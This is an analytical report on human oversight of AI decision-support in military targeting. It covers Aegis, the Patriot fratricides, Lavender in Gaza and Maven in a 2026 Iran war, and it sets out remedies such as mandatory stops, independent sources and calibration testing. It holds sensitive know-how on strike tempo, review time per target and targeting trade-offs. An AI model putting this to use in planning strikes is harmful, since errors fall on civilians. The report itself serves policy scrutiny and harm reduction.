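When an Aegis crew mistook a civilian airliner for an F-14, the system had the right data, but people had to interpret them. Altitude appeared as a number on a small display, so an officer had to compare successive readings to know whether the aircraft was climbing. After the first report of an F-14, the crew fitted later information to what they already feared, even though one officer suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial flight. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis had correctly identified the airliner and that the crew rejected this, and they use the case to show the harm that algorithm aversion can do. That description is too simple, because the crew did not weigh the machine's conclusion and overrule it. Their error was closer to anchoring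 on a false human report than to distrust of a computer.

The crews of two American Patriot air-defence batteries made the opposite mistake during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. On 23 March, Patriot software classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew believed it was heading for them, had about a minute to decide, and fired, killing both airmen. On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after the system classified it as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

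Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures, in which the software made an error and the organisation habitually relied on automatic settings. The equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had also failed to do so. The crew could see the aircraft's speed and course on their screen, but those came from the same radar track that the software had misclassified. Another headquarters might have known that a British aircraft was due, but British investigators noted that the battery still lacked much of its communications equipment and could not see the wider air picture.

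The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, later found that operators had learned in training to trust the software. It also pointed to the number of friendly flights. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in a month, while the Patriots faced nine ballistic missile attacks. If the software mistook one sortie in 5,000 for a missile, it would produce about eight false alarms, almost as many as the real attacks. Crews who had trained for heavy missile attacks had little reason to expect such a high proportion of false alarms.

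A general instruction to trust such systems more, or less, would have helped one crew and harmed the other, because more trust in the machine's data might have saved the airliner, while less might have saved the Tornado.

### What is known about Lavender

The best-known allegation that human review has become a formality concerns Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza. *Human-in-the-loop Dilemmas* (Sharma, 2024) examines the April 2024 report on Lavender by the magazines +972 and Local Call. The magazines' unnamed intelligence sources said that the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was male. The sources also said that the army had checked a sample by hand and knew that about one name in ten was wrong. At that rate, about 3,700 people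 on the list would not have been militants, though the army did not attack everyone on it.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine every target independently. *Algorithms, Lavender and the Art of War*, published by This is Beirut, reports the military's position that the tools assist and that a human operator validates each strike. An article in the legal journal JUSTICE cites the army's principle that only a military commander can decide to use force, but also lists automation bias as a challenge.

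Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) points out that in both accounts software gathers the data for a first look, and that the dispute is over how much analysis people did next. But NZ Herald reports that Lavender gives a percentage score for how likely a person is to belong to a militant group, which is hard to reconcile with calling it only a database. Kahn and colleagues, however, think the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably incorrect. They cite later reporting by the Washington Post and attribute the results to the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. The dispute is hard for outsiders to settle because, as *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) cautions, it is difficult without privileged access to identify what part such a system played in any particular use of force.

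If commanders knew about the errors and ordered their officers to proceed anyway, automation bias does not explain the approvals. An officer who approves a name in 20 seconds under such an order may still doubt the software. Kahn and colleagues argue more generally that when rules demand too much trust in an algorithm, the resulting harm comes from the organisation and not from the operator's psychology. Pressure from superiors to keep approving targets, which participants in a study do not face, may also explain why Israeli personnel were sceptical of AI in an experiment while their army reportedly approved its recommendations very quickly.

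NZ Herald also reports that intelligence reports to senior Israeli leaders did not indicate whether a human analyst or a machine had produced the information. In the Israeli experiment, people judged information differently depending on which had produced it. The omission prevented the leaders from making that adjustment and hid a reason for doubt from the people with the most authority to act on it.

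### When a human check adds information

A check adds information only if the person checking would probably see something different when the system is wrong. Suppose the river brigade's software marks the far bank as empty. A captain who opens the drone picture the software used will see an empty bank whether the enemy has left or is well hidden. Asking the neighbouring brigade whether anyone has fired at its scouts from that bank could expose the mistake.

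Even a check against a separate source may not help if it tests for the wrong thing. Officers reportedly confirmed that a person on Lavender's list was male, which would catch a woman listed by mistake but not a man mistaken for a militant because he had the same name or had been given the militant's old telephone.

An officer can check an AI system's recommendation without knowing how the system reached it, if there is another way to test it. For example, a patrol can find out whether the far bank of a river is empty. An opinion article in Responsible Statecraft argues that officers who approve AI-generated targets verify nothing, because they cannot inspect the premises behind the recommendation. That is true when the officer has only the system's file to go on.

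How useful a check is also depends on whether the person making it has already seen the program's answer. Suppose the officer judging the 100 sites sees that answer first and adopts it in half of the cases where the two would otherwise have disagreed. They now disagree about 13 sites instead of 26, and agree about 87 instead of 74. The drone still settles every disagreement correctly, but four program errors that the officer would have challenged now go unnoticed, so the final number of mistakes rises from two to six. A commander who took agreement as confirmation would feel more confident, even though the officer's check had become less useful.

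## When does deciding faster help, and when does it do harm?

Planners can catch mistakes by sending a drone for a second look, calling the neighbouring brigade or writing down their own opinion before anyone sees the system's output, but each of these checks takes time. Supporters of a high tempo, drawing on Boyd's OODA loop, reply that the enemy uses that time too.

DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* quotes Admiral Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, as saying on the twelfth day of the Iran war that AI lets leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". He said it cut some work from hours or days to seconds, and that people would always make the final decision to shoot. At a briefing after the first strikes, he spoke of engaging targets at "the speed of thought", according to GovCIO's *Iran Strikes Showcase American AI, Drone and Cyber Advances*.

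A few weeks before the war on Iran, Annett (2026) argued in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* that a force that commits first can narrow its opponent's choices until the opponent's behaviour becomes predictable. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Maven was supposed to do this by going through the damage reports after a strike and drawing up a new target list within minutes, leaving Iranian units little time for repairs.

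The clearest benefit came from a warning system. When American drones and aircraft came under threat on the first day, people needed 20 to 30 minutes to pass top-secret intelligence to a crew, because somebody had to convert it to a lower level of secrecy. Lieutenant General Michael Conley told the Senate that a small team used AI tools to do this in two or three seconds (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*). An aircraft flying at 300 kilometres an hour covers 100 to 150 kilometres in 20 to 30 minutes, but only about 250 metres in three seconds. Conley said the air force had data indicating that the tool had saved many aircraft, though Iran had still reportedly destroyed some 24 Reaper drones by May. Speed suits this task because a late warning can lead to the loss of an aircraft, whereas a false one usually leads only to a detour.

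Critics object that a high tempo rewards quick decisions more than sound orientation, the step Boyd thought mattered most. Annett supports speed but accepts that machines will do more of the orienting as decisions get faster. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) adds that a force that sees farther and strikes faster has much more information to process. If a staff has misread the enemy's purpose, deciding faster lets it act on that misreading more often before anyone corrects it.

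*The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (Arquilla, 2026) goes further and blames the US Air Force's obsession with tempo for the strike on the Minab school and others like it. That explanation is too simple for Minab, where the record had been wrong for years and the missiles were Tomahawks, which the navy normally fires. Three calculations with invented figures show why speed helps some decisions and harms others.

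### Bottleneck: the steps that AI does not speed up

Suppose a strike takes 72 hours from the commander's guidance to the start of the flying day, as in the air tasking cycle. AI makes some of the steps ten times faster, and those steps used to fill 24 of the 72 hours. They now take 2.4 hours, but the rest still take 48:

48 + 24/10 = 50.4 hours

Making those steps ten times faster has shortened the whole process by 30 per cent. Even if the software did them instantly, the process would still take 48 hours. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about processors in 1967.

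The value of saving 21.6 hours depends on the target. If an enemy headquarters is going to move in 60 hours, the saving turns a miss into a hit. If it is going to move in 40 hours, the bombers will miss it even with the time saved. If the target is a concrete bunker, they will find it with or without the saving.

CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* describes several bottlenecks of this kind in Iran. Aircraft needed maintenance and crews needed rest. Long-range missiles cost about 3.5 million dollars each, so CENTCOM probably rationed them. The pace of the campaign picked up after the first week because Iran's air defences had weakened enough for aircraft to fly closer and drop bombs costing less than 100,000 dollars. A program that drafts target lists faster would not have shortened any of these delays.

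### Waiting: a fixed building and a moving launcher

A staff can strike now, with a 10 per cent chance that the target is wrong, or make one more check that cuts the chance to 2 per cent. The check lowers the chance of a wrong strike by 0.08, so the staff should wait when

0.08 × harm of a wrong strike > cost of the delay

In other words, the check is worth making if a wrong strike would do more than 12.5 times as much harm as the delay.

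If hitting the wrong building instead of a suspected ammunition depot would do 100 units of harm, the check is worth 8 units. The depot will still be there in an hour, so the delay might do 1 unit of harm, and the staff should wait. The building in Minab was this kind of target. Although the opening strikes depended on surprise, commanders could have left one doubtful building for the next day.

Now suppose the target is a vehicle that looks like a missile launcher. The harm of a mistake is again 100 units, so an hour's check is still worth 8. But the launcher has an even chance of driving off within the hour and firing later, which would do 40 units of harm. Waiting therefore adds 20 units of harm on average, more than the check is worth, so the staff should strike at once. If the vehicle might be a crowded bus, the harm of a mistake could be 500 units. The check would then be worth 40,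 and the staff should wait.

Faster software can change these answers by shortening the check. If the check takes two minutes instead of an hour, the launcher has only about a 2 per cent chance of escaping during it, and the expected loss from the delay is about 1 unit. Checking first is then right in all three cases. A faster check helps most with moving targets, which are also the usual argument for striking faster.

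Officers in a real headquarters rarely know such probabilities, and they may disagree about how much harm a mistake would do. But they usually know whether a target can leave. If it can't, anyone who wants to skip the check should have to explain what would be lost by waiting.

### Volume: a thousand strikes in a day

If 1 per cent of targets are wrong, 1,000 strikes bring ten errors. Suppose 20 reviewers work round the clock for a day to prevent them:

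20 × 24 × 60 ÷ 1,000 = 28.8 minutes per target

If each reviewer works eight hours a day instead of around the clock, the time per target falls to 9.6 minutes. If two people must also examine every target, each has less than five minutes.

Arquilla calculates that at 500 targets a day, each target gets just under three minutes of thought, and that at the 1,000 an hour some planners want, each would get less than four seconds. These figures assume that one person reviews every target in turn. Twenty people working in parallel would have almost an hour per target in the first case and 72 seconds in the second. Arquilla's figures are right for a single commander who has to approve every strike personally, since adding reviewers would not give that commander more time for each one.

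The calculation also assumes that the review starts on the day of the strike. Planners can examine a fixed building months earlier, so they do not have to rush the review of a long first-day target list. The time limit is much harder to avoid for targets the staff finds during the fighting.

Hurrying can also raise the error rate. If doubling the number of strikes from 500 to 1,000 a day halves the time for reviewing each one, and the error rate rises from 1 to 2 per cent as a result, the number of errors quadruples from five to 20 a day.

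### The pace of the Iran campaign

The war that began on 28 February 2026 is the largest test so far of fast, AI-assisted targeting. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, says the scale and pace of the operations are new, since several armies already used AI in targeting.

American officials published running totals that can be used to calculate the pace of the strikes. CSIS gives the total for the first day, Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) gives the four-day total, and DefenseScoop gives the total by 11 March. Klare gives the White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, while O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) gives the same total for the first month. All the figures are approximate and exclude Israeli strikes.

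| Days of the war | Targets hit by American forces | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2–4 | 1,000 | 330 |
| 5–12 | 3,500 | 440 |
| 13–38 | 7,500 | 290 |

The first day's pace was about three times that of the next three days. Even so, Airwars found that the United States and Israel together claimed more targets in 100 hours than the American-led coalition had hit in its first six months against the Islamic State. They also hit about twice as many targets per day as Israel had averaged in the first weeks of its bombing of Gaza in 2023.

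### What the strikes achieved

The official view is that the campaign worked. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports Cooper as saying that American forces met their military objectives in less than 40 days by degrading Iran's ability to threaten the region. DefenseScoop reported that by 10 March, Iranian ballistic missile attacks had fallen by 90 per cent and drone attacks by 83 per cent. In March, The Economist's *The Iran war has been a stunning operational success* also judged the campaign a military success, crediting careful planning and massive firepower, but described the political aims as shifting daily.

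Those aims were much broader than hitting targets. They included destroying Iran's ballistic missile capabilities and guaranteeing that it would never have a nuclear weapon (Sullivan, *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?*, 2026). In May, Cooper himself told senators that Iran could still strike its neighbours on a small or moderate scale (Air Force Times, *Iran military threat is diminished but not eliminated, CENTCOM chief says*, 2026).

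Kyiv Post's *US Intel Says Iran Retains Most Missile Sites* reports that classified American assessments were gloomier, finding that Iran still had about 70 per cent of both its mobile launchers and its prewar missiles, and that about 90 per cent of its underground missile sites were at least partly working. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that this intelligence dates from less than a month after Defense Secretary Hegseth declared Iran's military "combat-ineffective for years to come". The reports rely on unnamed officials, but if they are right, most of Iran's missile force survived the campaign.

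Iran's attacks fell by 90 per cent even though it still had launchers. It may have been saving its missiles, as CSIS suggested in March. The number of attacks was a poor guide to what Iran had left, and the number of targets struck was a worse one because it measured American activity, as the body count did in Vietnam.

In July, American forces bombed the area around the Strait of Hormuz for two weeks to stop Iran attacking ships. O'Connor writes that Cooper, the commander of CENTCOM, then told Washington that the designated targets in Iran were mostly exhausted. But the two anonymous sources in the original report, Axios' *Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing* (2026), were describing only the targets of the two-week campaign. A fifth of the targets designated for the original campaign had still not been hit. CENTCOM could find targets faster than any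 earlier headquarters, but Cooper no longer saw any point in more bombing around the strait unless the president returned to major combat.

By early December the war was still undecided. CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reports that Iran was holding to seven conditions for reopening the strait, tankers were still being attacked, and the US Navy was blockading Iranian ports. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Targeting software can shorten the time between choosing a target and hitting it, but planners still have to work out why hitting it would make Iran's government give in.

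### Why the campaign does not isolate AI's effect

No direct comparison is possible because nobody fought the same war without AI, and the obvious substitutes are poor. According to CSIS, American forces worked on the first day from a target list that CENTCOM had built over many years. AI may have helped to rank those targets and match them with weapons, but planners had found many of them long before. The drop after the first day is consistent with this, because new targets take time to identify and validate.

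Cooper's own comparison also suggests that AI contributed less. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* (2026) reports that he called the first 24 hours "nearly double the scale" of the opening of the 2003 war in Iraq. American forces reached about half that scale in 2003 without anything like Maven. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that Maven made ten times as many strikes possible, though Cooper may have been comparing firepower rather than targets.

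Better evidence that AI raises the pace comes from Israel. Airwars cites reporting by +972 that, at 100 to 200 targets a day, the Israeli air force used to run out of targets worth hitting, and that an AI system called the Gospel let it keep finding them for much longer. This compares the same air force before and after the change, but it would also have found more targets if it had become willing to bomb more kinds of building.

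The outcome of the war is even less useful for judging the software. *Strategic Attack on Iran*, an article from Just Security, warns against crediting or blaming airpower alone when governments also use other means, and Maven is only one part of the air campaign. The blockade, the negotiations and Iran's willingness to endure losses all affected the result. So critics can't use the stalemate to show that AI targeting failed, just as Cooper can't use the fall in missile attacks to show that it succeeded.

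### When both sides speed up

Boyd's advantage is relative, so it shrinks when the opponent also gets faster. Suppose one country's headquarters needs ten hours to respond to an attack and its rival's needs twelve. A false report arrives that a patrol has opened fire, and the patrol's commander takes three hours to get a denial through. Both headquarters learn the truth hours before they can respond. If both become ten times faster, they can respond in 60 and 72 minutes. The first country is still ahead by the same proportion, but now either side could fire long before the denial arrives.

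Being able to fire doesn't force either side to do so, but each has a reason to go first if it expects the other to fire. Faster communication could also make things safer if a denial travelled as quickly as the warnings that reached American cockpits in seconds. The risk of unintended escalation rises when both sides speed up their attacks but not the messages that could correct a mistake.

Stock markets have already had a version of this problem. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes as trading programs reacted to one another. The Chicago futures exchange paused trading in one important contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover. The exchange could do this because it had authority over every trader. Two countries at war have no such authority over them, so they would have to agree on a pause in advance or rely on each other's restraint.

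*Battlefield Singularity* (2017), by the American analyst Elsa Kania, reported that some Chinese military writers expected combat to become too fast for the human mind to follow. A more recent article in the Chinese army's newspaper, China Military Online's *美军以Maven系统推动智能转型* (roughly, "The US military uses Maven to advance its intelligent transformation"), credits Maven with cutting the time between finding a target and striking it to minutes in Iran. But it also says that jamming, camouflage and city buildings make the system less accurate, and that at a high tempo its output may overload commanders and slow their decisions. The article suggests that a slower force might fight a faster one by giving it more false information than its commanders have time to sort out. It doesn't discuss escalation.

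Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* reports that American commanders want AI to support the steps leading to a strike but not control them, and asserts that China and Russia have no qualms about replacing people. The claim about China fits poorly with a Chinese army newspaper that treats an overloaded human commander as a defect. Even if false, the assertion can do harm, because a force that believes its rival has removed people from decisions has a reason to do the same.

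Iran showed that a much weaker side can also get faster. It reportedly used satellite pictures of American bases that MizarVision, a Shanghai company, had labelled with AI and published for free. The Washington Examiner reports that the pictures included air-defence batteries in Jordan, where drones destroyed a $500 million radar in early March. The order of events does not prove that Iran used the pictures for this attack.

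Iran's ambassador to the United Nations told the Security Council in November that military AI increases the risk of escalation and miscalculation. He represents one side in the war, but Annett, at the US National Defense University, shares part of his concern. She expects faster decisions to give politicians less chance to intervene. She wants people to keep direct control of decisions that commit a country to a course of action, even if machines take the initiative elsewhere.

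The pause in July shows how this division can work. Cooper gave his recommendation early in the week. President Trump was leaning towards a return to major combat, began to change his mind on Thursday evening, and ordered a halt on Friday after officials brought him that day's strike plan. Software could have produced the plan in minutes, but the advisers needed several days to persuade him, and that delay may have prevented a larger war.

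### Is the saved time spent on checking?

Supporters of AI planning reasonably answer the charge of haste by saying that a staff can use the time it saves to check more carefully. Suppose an officer handles ten targets in a ten-hour shift, spending 50 minutes on each collecting files and ten minutes checking them. If software cuts the collecting to five minutes, the officer could handle 40 targets with the same ten minutes of checking each, 20 targets with 25 minutes each, or the original ten with 55 minutes each. The commander chooses among these options by setting the number of targets.

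Delaporte (2026), in *Training as the Key Proving Ground for AI Enablement*, expects that once machines do most of the data work, staffs will use the time saved to understand the situation and state the commander's intent. Delaporte argues that AI allows this, but does not measure what staffs do with AI.

In RUSI's *The Hour That Worked*, Burak Oktenli suggests doing the checking before the operation. His example is the American attack on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, when seven B-2 bombers dropped 14 large bombs in about 25 minutes. Planners had spent years choosing and testing the weapon for those sites, so the crews had no hard choices to make. Oktenli accepts that this was an easier problem than a list of a thousand targets and that armies cannot script most combat in advance. He asks only that, however fast the operation moves, there be a fixed point where somebody must confirm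 that the data are still valid.

That would have been valuable at Minab, but Oktenli's claim that the compressed cycle removed the check there is an inference. Planners had years to look at the base's record without time pressure. As in Belgrade, spare time was not enough. A required check is more reliable because it does not depend on somebody deciding to make it.

Oktenli also points out that speed affects allies. In a NATO operation, each country's representative can refuse to take part in a strike that breaks national rules, but needs time to see the target and the evidence first. If approval takes seconds, representatives still have the right to refuse but no time to use it.

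The evidence from Iran on how staffs used the time they saved is mixed. If CNN's report of the bypassed warnings is right, commanders seem to have used it to hit more targets on the first day. The pace later fell, and CSIS thinks one likely reason was the time needed to validate new targets, which would mean staffs were still checking them. Neither CNN nor CSIS reports how long reviewers spent on each target before and after Maven arrived.

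Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that would prevent such harm and therefore don't get them. He cares more about whether anyone checks the result afterwards than whether a person or a machine made the decision. Without that check, a headquarters can count its strikes per hour but can't tell whether its error rate has gone up.

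## How can doubt be kept in front of the commander?

A headquarters can look for errors before an operation, at the moment of decision or after a strike. On-screen warnings are the most familiar check, but they appear when people have the least time to act on them. Armies have published few trials of these checks, so much of the evidence comes from hospitals, laboratories and accidents.

### Warnings, stops and second sources

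The simplest remedy is to show, beside each target, when someone last looked at it and how many original sources support its label. The date helps commanders spot old records, and the source count helps them spot copies that look like confirmation. The date takes a second to read, but someone has to record it first. A display is weak protection by itself, since commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about old intelligence before the Minab strike.

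People also stop reading warnings that are usually irrelevant. Suppose 12 of 1,000 targets are based on incorrect records. A warning on every record older than two years might cover all 12 but appear on 600 targets, so only one warning in 50 would matter. A warning limited to old records of buildings near homes might cover ten of the 12 and appear on only 80 targets, so one warning in eight would matter. It would miss two of the errors, but a busy officer would be more likely to take it seriously.

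A stop goes further, because the program will not send the order until somebody has made the check. Brian Strom and colleagues tested a similar stop in a randomised trial in American hospitals, published in 2010. They used software designed to keep doctors from prescribing two drugs that are dangerous together. Doctors who met a near-total block dropped the order 57 per cent of the time, compared with 13.5 per cent in a group without the block. The researchers ended the trial early because the block had delayed treatment for four patients.

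A military stop would probably have both effects. It suits a fixed building much better than a launcher that may drive away. It also needs an override for urgent cases, and a record of which officer used it and why.

The trigger for a stop matters as much as its firmness. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares six Senate bills, including one from Kirsten Gillibrand that would send uncertain or anomalous outputs to a person for extra review. That rule might well not have applied to the Minab school, because the database entry was definite and a program had no obvious reason to treat it as uncertain. A stop triggered by the age of the last observation would have applied, and a recent satellite picture would then have shown the playground.

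The check also has to use a separate source. In Belgrade, reviewers compared the coordinates with a file that already contained the same wrong estimate. AI makes a separate source more important. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute says that conventional planning involves many people with different expertise who check one another as they work, whereas a program's reasoning is almost impossible to follow. A headquarters that replaces those people with software therefore has to add a second source deliberately. An internet search takes minutes, but a new satellite picture may take hours and a patrol all night.

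### Testing confidence against results

Calibrated confidence tells a commander how much checking a label needs. One common way to test it is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, counted as 1 or 0. Suppose a model gives 100 detections a confidence of 0.9. If 90 are right, its score is

0.9 × (0.1)² + 0.1 × (0.9)² = 0.09

If only 70 are right, the score is 0.25, and lower scores are better. The overconfident model does no better by this measure than a model that gives every detection a confidence of 0.5, which would also score 0.25.

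Intelligence staffs can meet such a standard. In *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014), David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined about 1,500 forecasts by Canadian strategic intelligence analysts and found them well calibrated and, if anything, slightly underconfident. However, targeting staffs often never learn what happened, whereas these analysts had weeks or months to find out.

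Assessing results after each strike would supply many of the missing answers without delaying the strike. Even a random sample can reveal mistakes. If 1 per cent of strikes hit the wrong target, a sample of 100 has a 63 per cent chance of including at least one mistake, and a sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance. Analysts should also re-examine some sites the staff dismissed, because assessing strikes alone won't show which valid targets were wrongly rejected.

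The work takes analysts, but the administration that cut civilian-harm staff has also cut the resources for after-action reviews, according to Just Security.

Near misses can also reveal bad records. If a reviewer notices a clinic on a target list and deletes it, the error may remain in the database. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would create a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A draft from the House Armed Services Committee includes a similar programme for reporting and fixing AI incidents. Either could help only if somebody also corrects the records, which did not happen after an analyst spotted the Minab school.

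### Estimates and framings before answers

Anchoring is easiest to prevent before the software's answer appears. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think*, a 2021 study. Participants relied less on wrong AI advice when the design forced them to think, for example by making them decide before they saw the advice. Explaining the advice worked less well. Participants gave the most effective designs the worst ratings, so a staff may resist using them.

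In the river brigade, the intelligence captain would write "60 per cent empty, last look at midday" before opening the program's assessment. This takes a minute or two. Keeping the software away for a while isn't enough, as the Army War College team showed when it built its plan around the first recommendation it received. A written estimate can also become an anchor, and the cadets at West Point often kept their first answer even when the advice was right. The estimate is most useful when it differs from the program's assessment and somebody looks for new evidence as a result.

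A staff can also ask for several framings, or different accounts of what the problem is. Christopher Denzel, a Marine planner at US Forces Japan, proposes this in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not* (War on the Rocks, 2026). The planners there worked on a real campaign plan using a Claude Sonnet model inside Maven, on classified networks, and tried other models through a service called Ask Sage. Their headquarters has to keep forces ready, manage an alliance, carry out policy and conduct diplomacy.

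The models kept producing tidy descriptions of the command's purpose. Each organised the tasks well but failed somewhere, usually by subordinating one of the command's roles to another. Since a new framing took very little effort, the planners could generate several and examine where each failed. They eventually advised the commander to stop looking for a single framing and accept three roles, each with its own mission and priorities.

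Denzel worries that a balanced, complete-looking plan lets a staff avoid deciding what matters most. He has seen staffs accept coherent AI recommendations in place of a decision. He proposes briefing the commander on several framings and where each fails, in a form that others can audit later.

At the river, the aim might be framed as crossing by dawn, stopping the enemy reserve from reaching the road junction, or keeping the brigade strong enough to fight next week. The first aim favours the quick southern bend. The second might favour a feint there and a crossing at the village, and the third might justify asking for another day. The commander then has to choose which of these aims to compromise, a choice the table of scores had hidden.

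Denzel's account is first-hand but comes from one headquarters, with no comparison group. The method also doesn't correct factual errors. Three framings built on the August river survey all contain the wrong water level. Generating the framings takes minutes but arguing about them takes hours, which Denzel accepts because he thinks commanders should use the time AI saves in planning to slow down.

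### Practising with a broken system

In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, a 2008 laboratory study with 24 participants, Elin Bahner and colleagues trained people to run a simulated process plant with help from an automated adviser. Those who saw the adviser fail during training later checked its recommendations more thoroughly, though not always completely. The study was small and involved a different job, but its result fits the experience of the Patriot crews, who learned in training to trust their software.

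Exercises should include both network outages and false records. Cutting the network lets a staff practise working without the system and shows whether they still can. Leaving the system running with a few false records is a harder test, because the players get no warning that anything is wrong. For example, an umpire could make one building's record ten years out of date and see whether the staff asks for a new picture before striking it. These exercises take days away from other training, but they don't slow down real operations.

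America's 2026 defence act helps somewhat by ordering a task force to promote isolated test environments, where novices and experts can try AI tools without affecting live operations. Another of the Senate bills, from Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton, would require the Pentagon to study which human skills AI improves and which it erodes.

### Mission command without a perfect picture

These remedies are meant to give headquarters better knowledge or make it more aware of what it does not know. Under mission command, headquarters needs to know less, because a subordinate who knows the commander's purpose can change the method when the ground or the enemy differs from the plan. The subordinate then tells headquarters and the neighbouring units what has changed.

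*The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* traces the idea partly to nineteenth-century technology, which spread armies too widely and moved them too fast for one commander to control. The article also cites Boyd, who thought the German system reduced friction because superiors and subordinates needed to tell each other less. Officers who share a purpose can act on fewer messages, so fewer can arrive late or garbled.

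Faster networks weaken part of the case for delegating decisions. Suppose a report from the river takes 40 minutes to reach division, a decision takes 20, and the order takes 40 to come back. A battalion commander who decides alone in ten minutes saves an hour and a half. If software cuts the whole process through division to 15 minutes, he saves only five, and division can also see the neighbouring brigades, which the battalion cannot. The remaining reasons to delegate are that the battalion commander can see the mud and that the enemy may jam the link.

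Matei and Reed (2025) argue in *Mission Command’s Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* that AI strengthens mission command. They want units to send large amounts of data upwards and receive back only what they need. They cite research in which more information improves decisions up to a point and then makes them worse. They admit that a detailed live picture tempts senior commanders to closely supervise every tactical decision.

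Their article opens with a Ukrainian captain near Bakhmut, whose uncluttered screen shows enemy markers with threat levels and confidence scores. An alert marks a possible artillery staging point, and the captain requests a strike without reading the full reports. The captain has the authority to decide, but gets most of their understanding from the same software headquarters uses. If the alert is wrong, the captain and headquarters may make the same mistake. Mission command handles uncertainty well when the person on the spot knows something headquarters doesn't. An AI system therefore supports it best if local units can correct the shared picture and still act when the link fails.

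Whether commanders use AI to delegate or to centralise depends on their habits as well as the software. A commander used to controlling details will find Maven very useful for doing so. Observers credited mission command for much of Ukraine's early tactical success against a more centralised Russian army, though the Ukrainians were also defending familiar ground.

### The rules in December 2026

The main legal duty is in Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, which requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

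Better tools can make that duty more demanding. A headquarters whose software compares satellite pictures in two minutes can hardly call the comparison impractical for a fixed building. The same applies to protective markings. Just Security cites the visibly marked World Central Kitchen convoy that Israeli forces hit in April 2024. If software can reliably recognise such markings, a strike planned without that software becomes harder to defend.

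American policy on autonomous weapons, set out in Directive 3000.09 and last updated in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) explains that senior officials normally review such a weapon before development and again before use. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews for an urgent military need, and the Pentagon must then notify Congress in writing within 30 days. The 2023 version doesn't cover decision support, so these reviews don't apply to Maven's target lists.

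The House committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would change that by requiring rules for AI that materially influences decisions on the use of force, including operational planning, target development and the choice of weapons. Clark calls this a "big change". A presidential order of 5 June 2026 gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive, but Basumallik and colleagues find the House draft more detailed about what an update must contain.

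The Senate draft would require records of the data and logic behind target selection, which would help investigators after a mistake. It would also give more work to the Pentagon's independent testing office, whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds. Senator Elissa Slotkin's separate bill would require proof that AI used in applying force makes no more errors than trained operators. As Just Security notes, the Senate proposals do not specify how much time and information a reviewer needs, so an officer with 20 seconds per target might still satisfy them.

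One law already in force, the 2026 defence act, covers decision support. It requires the Pentagon to develop a common way of assessing its AI models by June 2027, and to assess its major systems by January 2028. A system is "major" if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, so Maven easily qualifies. But Congress set no minimum standard of performance, and a targeting tool with 50 users would not have to be assessed, however much damage its errors could do.

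International declarations are broader but are not binding. The American-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, launched in 2023, explicitly includes decision-support systems and asks states to train users against automation bias. More than 50 states have endorsed it, though not China or Russia. At a summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed a further set of principles, but the United States and China did not.

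Rules written only for AI would also not cover other automated tools. Human Rights Watch (2026) has documented Israel's use of automated digital tools in Gaza, only some of which use AI.

### After the September hearing

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body that investigates human rights but cannot advance legislation, held the congressional hearing of 16 September 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The five witnesses came from advocacy groups, research institutes and a university. None was a serving Pentagon official, so members could not ask one how long reviewers had spent on each target in Iran. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

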